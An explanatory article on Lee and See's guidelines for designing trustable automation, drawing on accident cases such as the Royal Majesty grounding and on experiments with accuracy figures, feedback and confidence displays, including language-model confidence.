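# Design guidelines for trustable automation: showing performance, process and purpose

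## What problem were the guidelines meant to solve?

Trustable automation is automation designed to help people judge how far to trust it. The term comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. In *Trust in automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See proposed guidelines for designing it and training its operators, after reviewing research on trust in fields ranging from neurology to the study of organisations. They defined automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes ships' autopilots, paper mill controllers and current AI systems. The guidelines were meant to keep people from relying on automation when they should not and from refusing it when it would help. Broadly, under the guidelines, designers should show people how well a system has performed, how it works and what it is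 for.

### Misuse and disuse

The usual names for these failures, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. One of Lee and See's examples of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes out, the cable to the antenna of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed, and the autopilot stopped correcting for the wind and sea that were pushing the ship west. According to a 1997 *Safety Recommendation* to the cruise industry from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the receiver, in a chart room behind the bridge console, sounded a one-second alarm and showed two very small abbreviations on its own screen. The main display switched from satellite positions to estimated ones with no visible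 change.

For the next 33 hours the officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the figures from the same receiver, so the plot always agreed with the display. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge showed the right position, but nobody properly compared the two. Lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the route, and the officer on watch did nothing. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. The accident injured nobody and cost about $7 million. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, followed by poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. It also suggested that careful officers had stopped checking because the GPS had been reliable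 for three and a half years.

Disuse can do more harm than that. Air traffic controllers on Guam had a radar system that could warn them of aircraft flying below a safe altitude. It gave so many nuisance alerts that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, restricted it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, according to the *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). On 6 August 1997 Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from the airport, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. The FAA's history of the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, notes that the hill lay inside the system's original coverage area. The NTSB concluded that without the restriction, the system would have given controllers about 64 seconds' warning, enough time to reach the crew (reprinted in *KAL801 Findings*, 2022). The probable cause was the crew's handling of the approach, and the restricted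 warning system was a contributing factor.

Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and they blamed designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. For example, if one approach in 10,000 is dangerously low, and the system wrongly flags one safe approach in 100, controllers get roughly 100 false warnings for every real one.

### Trust and reliance

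Reliance is the behavior of using automation or following its advice. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability.

When Lee and See wrote, the most widely cited definition of trust came from Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who in 1995 described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Lee and See kept the idea of vulnerability but treated trust as an attitude. They used a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They separated trust from behaviour because an operator's reliance on automation depends on more than trust, so researchers can't infer one directly from the other. An operator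 may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but use it anyway because she doubts herself more. In one study of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, where they had more confidence in their own sense of direction.

Trust matters much more when operators cannot work out what a system is going to do. In a stable workplace with fixed procedures they often can, but as automation grows more complex, a full understanding becomes impractical, and unforeseen situations arise that no procedure covers. The operator then relies on trust, acting on a general expectation about the machine because she cannot check each step. She may also have lost evidence she used to have. Lee and See quote a worker from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 field study of computerised plants who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour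 of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable working away from them. An operator in that position gets most of her information from the display, which is why Lee and See put so much emphasis on what it contains.

### Performance, process and purpose

Suppose a dispatcher has to send medical supplies to a village clinic, and a computer aid recommends sending the light truck by the valley road. Lee and See sort what she might want to know into performance, process and purpose, categories that Lee had worked out with Neville Moray in 1992.

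Performance is what the automation does and has done. The dispatcher would want to know how often the aid's past choices got a load to its destination on time, and whether those trips included driving in heavy rain and on unpaved roads.

Process is how the automation works. Here she needs to know whether the aid weighs distance against the risk of getting stuck, and whether it uses today's flood reports or only a map.

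Purpose is the reason somebody built the automation and the use they intended for it. If a parcel company commissioned the aid to save fuel on city deliveries, the designers didn't intend it for the clinic run. An excellent record and a sound algorithm would then give her less reason to trust the aid than they seem to.

People use what they know about an aid's performance, process or purpose to infer the others. A dispatcher who knows that the aid is meant to save fuel can guess why it avoids the longer ridge road, and one who has seen it avoid that road a dozen times can guess the rule it follows. Trust suffers when the pieces conflict, for example when the maker advertises the aid as an emergency tool but it keeps choosing the cheapest van. Trust also tends to be fragile when it rests on only one of the three. If the dispatcher knows only the success rate, a bad week removes her only reason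 to trust the aid.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to apply to automation, because between people it corresponds to benevolence, and a routing program has no goodwill towards anyone. Lee and See answered that automation embodies its designers' intentions, so a user can sensibly ask about those. Trust can also begin with purpose. Bonnie Muir had argued that trust in machines would grow as trust between people often does, from predictable behaviour towards something like faith. In her later experiments with Moray, however, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with a high level of faith in it, before they had seen it do much.

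### When trust is appropriate

Increasing people's trust in a machine is not an improvement if that trust isn't warranted. Lee and See judged how appropriate trust is by its calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is how well a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is called overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is called distrust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, with how often the answers were right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The models' own confidence scores followed their accuracy much more closely, but their standard explanations did not convey this information to people.

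Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the dispatcher tries three versions of the routing aid that are right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and her trust in them, on the same scale, is 76%, 78% and 80%. Her trust is almost perfectly calibrated for the middle version, but its resolution is low because it barely changes between a poor tool and a very good one.

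Specificity is about what trust attaches to. Functional specificity means trusting each function separately. Suppose the aid is good at routes but bad at matching vehicles to loads. If the dispatcher stops following any of its advice after two overloaded vans, her trust lacks functional specificity. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes over time and between situations. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers fitted three and a half years of GPS performance, but not that particular voyage.

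Railway signallers seem to manage this better. In a survey for *Understanding Is Key* (2018), they all agreed that their automatic route-setting system worked well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it worked well during disruption. The researchers suggested that signallers may learn when to take over. But even when their trust is well placed, the automation helps them least when they have the most work.

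Automation can be trustworthy, meaning that it performs efficiently and reliably, without being trustable, meaning that it lets people form appropriate trust in it. The GPS on the Royal Majesty was trustworthy for years but hardly trustable, because when it failed almost nothing on the bridge looked different. Lee and See considered perfectly reliable automation unachievable, given design errors, maintenance problems and unforeseen conditions, so they wanted automation to be trustable as well. Making automation trustworthy can conflict with making it trustable, since the best-performing algorithms are sometimes the hardest to understand.

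### How distrust sustains itself

Lee and See's model of trust and reliance suggests that experience alone may not correct trust that is too high or too low, so designers may need to help. In the model, trust influences whether a person relies on the automation, reliance determines much of what she sees of it, and what she sees shapes her trust. A dispatcher who distrusts the routing aid does not use it, so she collects little evidence about it and her distrust persists even if the makers have since fixed the fault.

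How much people can learn about automation they aren't relying on depends on the kind of automation. If a system highlights possible targets on a screen, a person who doesn't rely on its marks can still compare them with what she sees herself. But an operator who runs a pump by hand can't see how well its automatic controller would perform. Lee and See gave this as one reason why trust in such controllers doesn't fully recover after their reliability improves.

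Small differences in initial trust can grow. For example, two operators may start with almost the same trust in a controller, but one switches it on, sees it succeed and trusts it more, while the other works by hand and learns nothing about how well it performs. The feedback between trust and use can also contribute to overtrust, because people monitor a highly trusted system less often and so miss some of its faults.

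Trust also has inertia. Lee and Moray described how it changed in a simulated plant with a first-order differential equation. In this equation, a fault has its largest effect immediately, and the remaining effect decays exponentially. The time constant measures how fast trust adjusts to the machine's actual condition. Their time-series model accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance. The fit is good, but operators in a simplified laboratory plant have fewer reasons to switch a controller on or off than operators in a real control room.

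### Scoring reliance on both sides

Whether a design appears to have improved reliance depends on how researchers count correct decisions. A person can be correct by following right advice (correct acceptance, which some studies call a hit) or by overriding wrong advice (correct rejection). Combining the two in a single total can obscure how often each occurred. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and that whoever overrides a wrong one then finds the right answer.

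| | Accepts everything | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances, out of 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Correct rejections, out of 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Agreement with the aid | 100% | 68% |

The accuracy of final decisions does not show whether a person thought about the advice, and measuring agreement gives a higher score to someone who never does. Even so, 16 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reported accuracy, though usually alongside other measures.

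Overall accuracy can also mislead, because when an aid is usually right, people can make more correct decisions by accepting more of its advice without getting any better at spotting errors. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a change makes people ten percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong. In every 100 decisions, they will gain eight right ones and lose two. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of input, reported a similar pattern. Adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

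Many recent experiments also ask for the person's own answer before showing the advice, because agreement may otherwise mean only that the person already had the same idea. Researchers then look at the cases where the advice conflicts with the first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible outcomes, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a similar set to calculate two rates for advice from language models: the share of helpful advice that people took up and the share of wrong advice that they resisted. Neither rate includes cases where the person and the system independently make the same mistake, although older scoring schemes count these as over-reliance.

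A person can score low on correct rejection and still be acting reasonably because, as Lee and See noted, it can be reasonable to rely on imperfect automation even though some outcomes will be wrong. If the dispatcher is right 60% of the time on her own, the aid is right 80% of the time, and nothing on the screen distinguishes its good recommendations from its bad ones, she does best to accept them all. She will then reject none of the 20% that are wrong, and changing that requires a better display or better training.

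## What did Lee and See recommend, and on what evidence?

Lee and See ended their review with three short lists of advice, which they called tentative. The main list, "Make automation trustable", has seven items. The right-hand column below matches each item to performance, process or purpose, based on Lee and See's definitions.

| Guideline | Basis of trust it serves |
|---|---|
| Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust | All three, since it sets the aim for the other items |
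| Show the automation's past performance | Performance |
| Show its process and algorithms through intermediate results that operators can understand | Process |
| Simplify its algorithms and operation so that it is easier to understand | Process |
| Show its purpose, design basis and range of applications in terms of users' goals | Purpose |
| Train operators on its expected reliability, the mechanisms behind its behaviour and its intended use | Performance, process and purpose |
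| Carefully evaluate human-like features, such as a synthetic voice that converses with the user | None directly, since a voice can change trust without informing anyone |

Designing for appropriate trust sometimes means lowering trust. If the routing aid does badly on unpaved roads and a new display leads the dispatcher to override it there, the design has improved even if she now rates the aid lower.

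An intermediate result is a partial output that a person can inspect before the system gives its final answer. The aid might list every candidate route with its estimated driving time and flood risk, and the dispatcher might notice that one of them crosses a bridge she knows to be closed. The results have to be comprehensible because, as Lee and See warned, making information available does not ensure appropriate trust. People reason about evidence, but they also judge a machine by its reputation or category and respond to it emotionally. Lee and See thought that emotion influenced reasoning more than the reverse, so showing people correct figures may not change their trust much.

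Lee and See thought a simpler algorithm might be worth some loss of capability where results depend on the operator trusting the system appropriately. Suppose a complex routing aid is right 90 times in 100, and the dispatcher accepts everything because she can't tell when it is wrong. A simpler aid is right 85 times, but she understands it well enough to correct eight of its 15 errors. She also wrongly overrides one good recommendation, so she gets 92 decisions right. A less observant dispatcher would do better with the complex aid, and Lee and See left the trade-off as a question for research.

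In the item on purpose, the design basis means the conditions the engineers built the system to handle. A note that the aid is for small vans on paved roads would help the dispatcher more than a general statement about efficient logistics, because she can compare the note with the trip she has to plan.

### Situations, organisations and culture

Lee and See's companion list covers how context affects what automation can do. They advised designers to reveal the context, help operators classify their situation, and "show how past performance depends on situations". They also recommended that training cover the effects of the situation and that evaluators judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity.

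Showing performance by situation matters a great deal to someone deciding about a single case. Suppose the routing aid has planned 200 trips and 180 of them arrived on time. A display that follows only the main list would show 90%. But suppose 171 of the 180 trips in dry weather were on time (95%), and only nine of the 20 in heavy rain were (45%). In heavy rain, the overall figure would give the dispatcher far too much confidence, and the display could produce the overtrust it was meant to prevent. The breakdown is less reliable for rain because it rests on only 20 trips, and a more detailed breakdown would leave even fewer in each group.

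The same list includes a recommendation, largely unrelated to displays, that automation should have the final authority for some time-critical decisions. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analysed one such case, an engine failure during takeoff. The crew should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed and continue if it has reached that speed, but they have only a second or two to recognise the alert, interpret it and act. Inagaki built a probabilistic model that accounted for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. Under this model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below the critical speed, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached it and the pilot may hesitate.

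Inagaki also proposed replacing the message "Engine failure" with "Go" or "Abort", so that pilots would not have to work out what the alert implied. However, in experiments Inagaki ran with Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority shifted between pilot and computer. When people have only seconds to act, they may not have time to use even a well-designed display.

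The remaining list covers organisations and culture. Lee and See advised designers to consider what people learn about automation indirectly, through their organisation, and to allow for individual and cultural differences when evaluating a system. They wanted training to address cultural expectations of automation, and to take account of gossip so that operators' beliefs match what the system can do. In one experiment they cited, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the slowing.

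The evidence on individuals and cultures was thinner. Lee and See said they had extrapolated this list from relatively little research on automation and a larger body of work on trust between people. For example, they cited a survey about trust in other people, in which 501 American respondents were more trusting than 1,136 Japanese respondents. In one experiment that did involve automation, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation surprisingly detected more of its failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%).

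### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Much of what Lee and See knew about faults came from experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt a version of this plant in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moves raw milk from a vat to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output, cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Researchers can introduce faults and ask operators after each run how much they trust the pump.

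Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported two experiments with such a plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't.

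John Lee and Moray used a similar plant for their 1992 paper. According to Lee and See, trust fell after a temporary fault and then recovered, while a lasting fault reduced trust until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

The 1992 paper also gave some support to the division into performance, process and purpose. Operators rated their trust separately on each. Changes in how well the system performed explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, and a fault had its largest effect on the process ratings. The three ratings should have moved together if they had all reflected one general impression.

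Perhaps the most useful result for designers that Lee and See reported is that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant error did. This makes sense, because an operator can compensate for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10% more than she requests, and she wants 88 litres a second, she can ask for 80. She can't do this if the error changes each time, even if it is small. In another study they cited, people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Together these results suggest that explaining a known weakness need not drive users away, which is a reason to be open about a system's limits.

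The finding about unpredictable faults may be less secure than it looked in 2004. Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with 12 male students in Japan and analysed the nine who had not let the plant crash. The pump delivered exactly the requested flow, 10% more, or an amount that varied at random with a standard deviation of 2% of the requested flow. These differences had no significant main effect on overall trust in the pump. Random errors in the pump's display did lower trust, from 83 with an accurate display to 75 on a 100-point scale.

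FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, by Jieun Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. That verdict covers Muir and Moray's claims about how trust develops with experience as well as their claims about faults. The null result on faults came from only nine people, so it is weak evidence against the original. Some of them never identified the errors, possibly because the default flow was 20 litres a second, whereas the original plant had displayed values of about 80. Participants in the replication also left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the 1996 experiments, so the two groups experienced the machine quite differently.

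### How reliable is reliable enough?

Trust falls as automation becomes less reliable, and some researchers had found a level of reliability below which it falls rapidly. Lee and See collected estimates of 90%, 70% and 60% for that level. The 70% estimate came from the study of a car navigation aid mentioned earlier. Lee and See concluded that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse, because the timing of failures, their consequences and people's expectations all matter. A designer therefore can't assume that people will trust an aid just because it is right 85% of the time.

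Lee and See cited evidence that people trust automation less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves, and that its worst behaviour affects trust more than its typical behaviour. This is a fair argument for showing past performance, since a complete record could correct an impression based on one bad week, but none of those results came from showing people a record.

### Features that raise trust regardless of capability

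A display can also change trust without showing anything about what the system can do. Lee and See cited an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In another study, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so.

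Experiments with decision aids found similar effects on reliance. When a system highlighted possible targets, more realistic images increased people's trust and made them rely more on its cues. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. More urgent warnings increased compliance even when many of them were false. These results are a good reason to aim for appropriate trust, because they show that a designer can easily increase trust in a bad system.

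Lee and See thought designers could use the same effects to help people. Degraded images reduce trust, so designers might deliberately lower a display's image quality when the system is less capable. Lee and See suggested that varying how synthetic a voice sounds might work the same way, but cited no test of this.

Lee and See had less direct evidence for their caution about human-like features. In one study, people trusted a system more when it used only synthetic speech than when it mixed synthetic and human speech. This shows that consistency matters, but not that a human-like voice makes people expect too much. Lee and See inferred that danger from people's tendency to attribute human qualities to machines, and their advice to evaluate such features carefully was suitably modest.

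### How much of the evidence tested the designs?

Most of these experiments changed the automation and measured trust. They showed that people respond to faults, reliability and predictability, which a theory of trust has to explain, but they did not compare different ways of informing operators. The experiments on images and photographs changed the display, but mostly in ways that made people more or less trusting overall. To test a guideline properly, researchers would have to give people the recommended information and measure whether they relied on the automation more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

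Three of the studies that Lee and See cited concern performance information, though none involved a running record of a system's successes and failures. In one, participants had to combine signals from several sources, which the researchers displayed at different brightness levels according to their reliability. Participants gave the reliable sources more weight. In another, pilots used a tool that predicted the paths of aircraft. Knowing that the tool was only partly reliable helped them divide their attention appropriately between the predictions and the raw data. The third provided some evidence that training air traffic controllers on how an aid's reliability varies with the situation made their trust more appropriate.

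Briefly returning an automated task to people produced one of the clearer improvements in the review, although this measure is not on any of the lists. Participants in a flight simulation handled several tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. After the researchers gave the monitoring back to them for ten minutes, they were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures. This may have worked by keeping them practised or attentive, without giving them any new information about the automation.

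The support for the other items on the main list was mostly theoretical. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose had high initial faith in it, but this was an effect on trust, and it would be harmful if the automation were poor. Lee and See described no experiment that tested whether people's reliance changed when they were shown intermediate results or when the algorithm was simplified. They acknowledged many of the gaps, including that little work had examined how displays affect emotion. Researchers had also not yet studied how trust develops in groups that share responsibility for automation, where each person also has to judge whether the others trust the machine appropriately.

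## Does showing past performance help people know when to rely on a system?

Showing past performance can help people know when to rely on a system, but mainly when it separates the cases the system handles well from those it handles badly. Lee and See advised designers to show past performance, which they can do in at least four ways. They can state one overall accuracy figure, such as "right 75% of the time", give feedback after each case on whether the system was right, or break the record down by situation. They can also add a confidence display, which shows the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right in each case. This estimate is a forecast, but designers can check it against past results.

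### What each kind of display is worth

Suppose a coastguard officer has an aid that identifies ships from camera images. It is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and half the ships pass in fog. On her own, the officer uses radio calls and port schedules, so fog doesn't affect her accuracy, which is 80%.

| What she does | Right in clear weather | Right in fog | Right overall |
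|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Never follows it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Follows it only in clear weather | 90% | 80% | 85% |

An overall figure of 75% would be accurate, but it would lead her to ignore the aid, because she does better alone, and so she would miss the extra five points. A record broken down by weather would show her when to rely on the aid to gain them.

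If she gets running feedback and notes the weather next to each result, she can eventually work out how accurate the aid is in each kind of weather. But if she only keeps a general impression of recent results, a clear week will make her trust the aid most just as the fog comes in. Chance also makes it hard for her to tell whether the aid is better or worse than she is, because over 20 cases in mixed weather it will usually be right between 13 and 17 times, or 65% to 85%.

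A confidence display could do better than the breakdown by weather. Suppose that in fog the aid is right 90% of the time about nearby ships and 30% of the time about distant ones, and that its confidence is high for the nearby ships and low for the distant ones. If half the ships in fog are nearby, and she follows the aid only when its confidence is high, she will be right 87.5% of the time.

These examples follow a general rule. Let *a* be the aid's chance of being right in a particular case and *h* the officer's. Her best possible accuracy is the average of max(*a*, *h*) over all cases if she knows both chances in each case, and max(average *a*, average *h*) if she knows only the averages. These accuracies differ only when the better choice changes from case to case. If the aid's accuracy ranged from 85% to 95%, she should always follow it, and even a perfect confidence display would not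 improve her accuracy.

By the same rule, she needs to know her own accuracy as well as the aid's. If she was right only 50% of the time in fog, she should follow the aid there, even though that is where its record is worst. A display that showed only the aid's performance might discourage her from using it in fog, where it would help.

### Stated accuracy

People respond to an overall accuracy figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments with laypeople, which measured trust by how often people revised their own predictions to match a model's and how much they said they trusted it. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure depended on what people had observed. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) reviews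 earlier research and likewise reports that a claim of high accuracy raised trust, but less so once users had experienced lower accuracy in practice.

Experience with a system may override false claims about its reliability. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers in which people managed a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Some were told that the aid was more or less reliable than it was. Over two or four days of work, these statements did not affect how often people followed the aid.

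People's trust in a system may depend on whether they see an accuracy figure, as well as on how high it is. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested different accuracy statements in a task where people tried to detect deception with a model's help. People generally trusted the model less when the stated accuracy was lower, but they trusted it more when they saw a figure of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, than when they saw no figure. Explaining the percentage as a frequency, such as "right in 50 cases out of 100", mostly removed this effect.

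Frequencies seem to help experts too. In a 1998 study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, which Schuler also reviews, 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test had a disease. They were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and 46% when given frequencies.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but this did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the joint performance of person and system. The coastguard example would lead us to expect this, because the officer could understand the 75% figure perfectly and still not know what to do about the next ship.

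Designers also have to decide which accuracy they mean. Schuler gives an example of an alarm in 100 cases, 40 of which contain a real threat. The alarm sounds for 32 of the threats and for 24 of the 60 harmless cases. Four different figures describe its performance:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that set off the alarm (hit rate) | 32 / 40 | 80% |
| Alarms that signal a real threat (positive predictive value) | 32 / 56 | 57% |
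| Silences that are correct (negative predictive value) | 36 / 44 | 82% |
| All cases the alarm gets right | 68 / 100 | 68% |

Someone who has just heard the alarm needs to know how likely it is that there is a threat, which is 57%. The 80% that a maker could honestly advertise is the chance that the alarm will sound if there is a threat. Bagheri and Jamieson gave people an aid's hit rate in a flight simulation and found no improvement in performance, according to Schuler. This may be partly because the hit rate was the wrong figure to give.

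### Learning from results

Quick feedback on each result can teach people how far to rely on a system. In experiments for Schuler's dissertation, participants steered a marker on one display while an imperfect aid warned of threats on another. They could accept a warning or take time to check the images themselves. With feedback after each trial, they learned separately how far to trust the aid when it gave a warning and when it didn't, and their behaviour moved towards the theoretical optimum. Participants who also received figures on the aid's reliability adjusted slightly faster, so when feedback is this good, such figures seem mainly to speed up early learning.

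People adjust at different speeds when an aid improves and when it gets worse. Hutchinson and colleagues had participants classify vessels with an aid whose reliability changed between 55% and 95%. When the aid started badly and improved, people slowly came to use it more, but when it started well and got worse, their use fell by a larger amount. In a second study by the same researchers, participants at first used the aid too little and were slow to change. Both results fit the inertia that Lee and Moray found in their simulated plant.

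Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether they or the system was right. The coastguard officer may never learn the identity of a ship that sails on, so she can judge the aid only by whether its answers look plausible. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* cites research in which non-experts often accepted incorrect labels, and so thought the system was more accurate than it was. General-purpose AI models may have no stable record to show, because the models and their uses keep changing.

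### Breaking the record down: friend or unknown?

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian research that provides some of the better evidence for a more specific record. A soldier's rifle carries a device that sends a laser signal to a target. If the target wears a working transponder, the device gets a reply and identifies a friend. If there is no reply, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend without a working transponder. The device is much more reliable when it reports a friend than when it reports "unknown", and an overall accuracy figure would hide the difference.

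Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in a simulation published in 2009. Participants worked with no aid or with one that was 67% or 80% reliable. The aid was always right when it reported a friend. The researchers told some participants how reliable its other response was and left the rest to judge from experience. The informed participants relied on the aid more appropriately. Bryant reports that the uninformed participants had difficulty estimating reliability, and that their beliefs about it did not closely match how much they relied on the aid.

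The researchers defined "appropriately" using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity, or how well a person can tell enemies from friends, from response bias, or how ready she is to shoot when unsure. For any aid, researchers can calculate the best response bias from the proportion of enemies and how serious each kind of mistake is, then compare it with participants' actual bias.

Suppose two thirds of "unknown" targets are enemies and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The odds are two to one that the target is an enemy, so a soldier should hold fire only if what she sees is more than twice as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If four fifths are enemies, it should be more than four times as likely. In real combat, shooting a friend or a civilian would usually count as the worse mistake, so she would need much less evidence to hold fire. Knowing the aid's reliability helps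 her set this threshold, but it doesn't help her tell friends from enemies by sight. The experiment therefore supports disclosure as a way to correct how much people rely on an aid in general, but doesn't show that it helps them spot the particular cases where the aid is wrong.

A later experiment in the same programme, by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, compared ways of displaying an aid's reliability. One display used a graphic that degraded and dimmed as reliability fell, and sensitivity improved with it. Participants also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately. Displays with the same information can therefore have different effects, and it seems to help if people can't read the answer without also seeing how reliable it is.

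### Confidence displays in the cockpit

The best-known evidence for confidence displays comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

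The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The experiment directly compared an overall figure with a confidence display, and it tested experienced pilots on an outcome that matters for safety. Pilots could act on a low-confidence warning because they could see how the aircraft responded and try something else. However, this was a single experiment with 15 people in each group.

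Results elsewhere are more mixed. Schuler reviews an early experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, in which alarms indicated four levels of likelihood instead of just sounding or staying silent. These alarms helped only when participants' other task was difficult. The experiment had only six participants, although they completed about 8,000 trials. In a 2017 experiment by Fletcher and colleagues, people looked for possible enemy submarines on a simulated radar screen. A likelihood display changed their response bias and where they directed their attention, but it did not improve their sensitivity.

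### When confidence only changes how often people agree

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, ran an experiment that shows that a display can strongly affect people's answers without helping them see any better. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then displayed a confidence level that the image contained a target, and the students decided whether it did. The confidence levels were perfectly calibrated, so when the aid showed 75%, three quarters of the images contained a target.

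The table gives results for the clearer images. Spain and Bliss reported the false alarm rates and how often students said they saw a target, and the other figures are calculated from those averages.

| Aid's confidence in a target | Targets students reported | False alarms on empty images | Correct answers | Correct answers if students had followed the figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 81% | 63% | 70% | 75% |
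| 50% | 64% | 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 25% | 59% | 26% | 70% | 75% |

As confidence rose, students found more of the targets but also raised far more false alarms. They did not get better at telling images with a target from images without one. If anything, they were worst at 75%, where the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate was 18 percentage points, compared with 33 points at 25%. Spain and Bliss treated the extra false alarms as a drawback of the display and compared them to automation bias, the habit of using a machine's cues in place of one's own thinking. This seems a little harsh, because someone who knows that three quarters of the images contain a target should say "yes" more often, and doing so will produce some extra false alarms.

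The display probably helped overall, since students were right more often when the figure was informative than when it was 50%. But at 75% and 25% they would have done even better by ignoring the image and following the figure, so they apparently gave too much weight to their one-second glimpse of the image.

A confidence display can only help people tell cases apart if it labels them differently. The display didn't show which six of the 24 clear images marked 75% were empty. An aid that is right 75% of the time could show "75%" next to every answer. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, and showing it might change how often people agreed with the aid, but it wouldn't help them decide which answers to rely on.

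People can also take confidence as a general sign of quality. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and told others that it was an obsolete one with inferior scores. The aid worked identically for both groups. When the images were blurrier and the aid's confidence was 50%, students with the "expert" aid raised false alarms on 68% of empty images, compared with 58% for students with the "novice" aid. The description made no significant difference when the images were clear or the aid's confidence was low. A good reputation seems to have had the most influence when people were least able to judge for themselves.

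### Confidence in language models

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all. Developers can often calculate a numerical confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, but users rarely see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured what information users lose as a result. They studied 301 people and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

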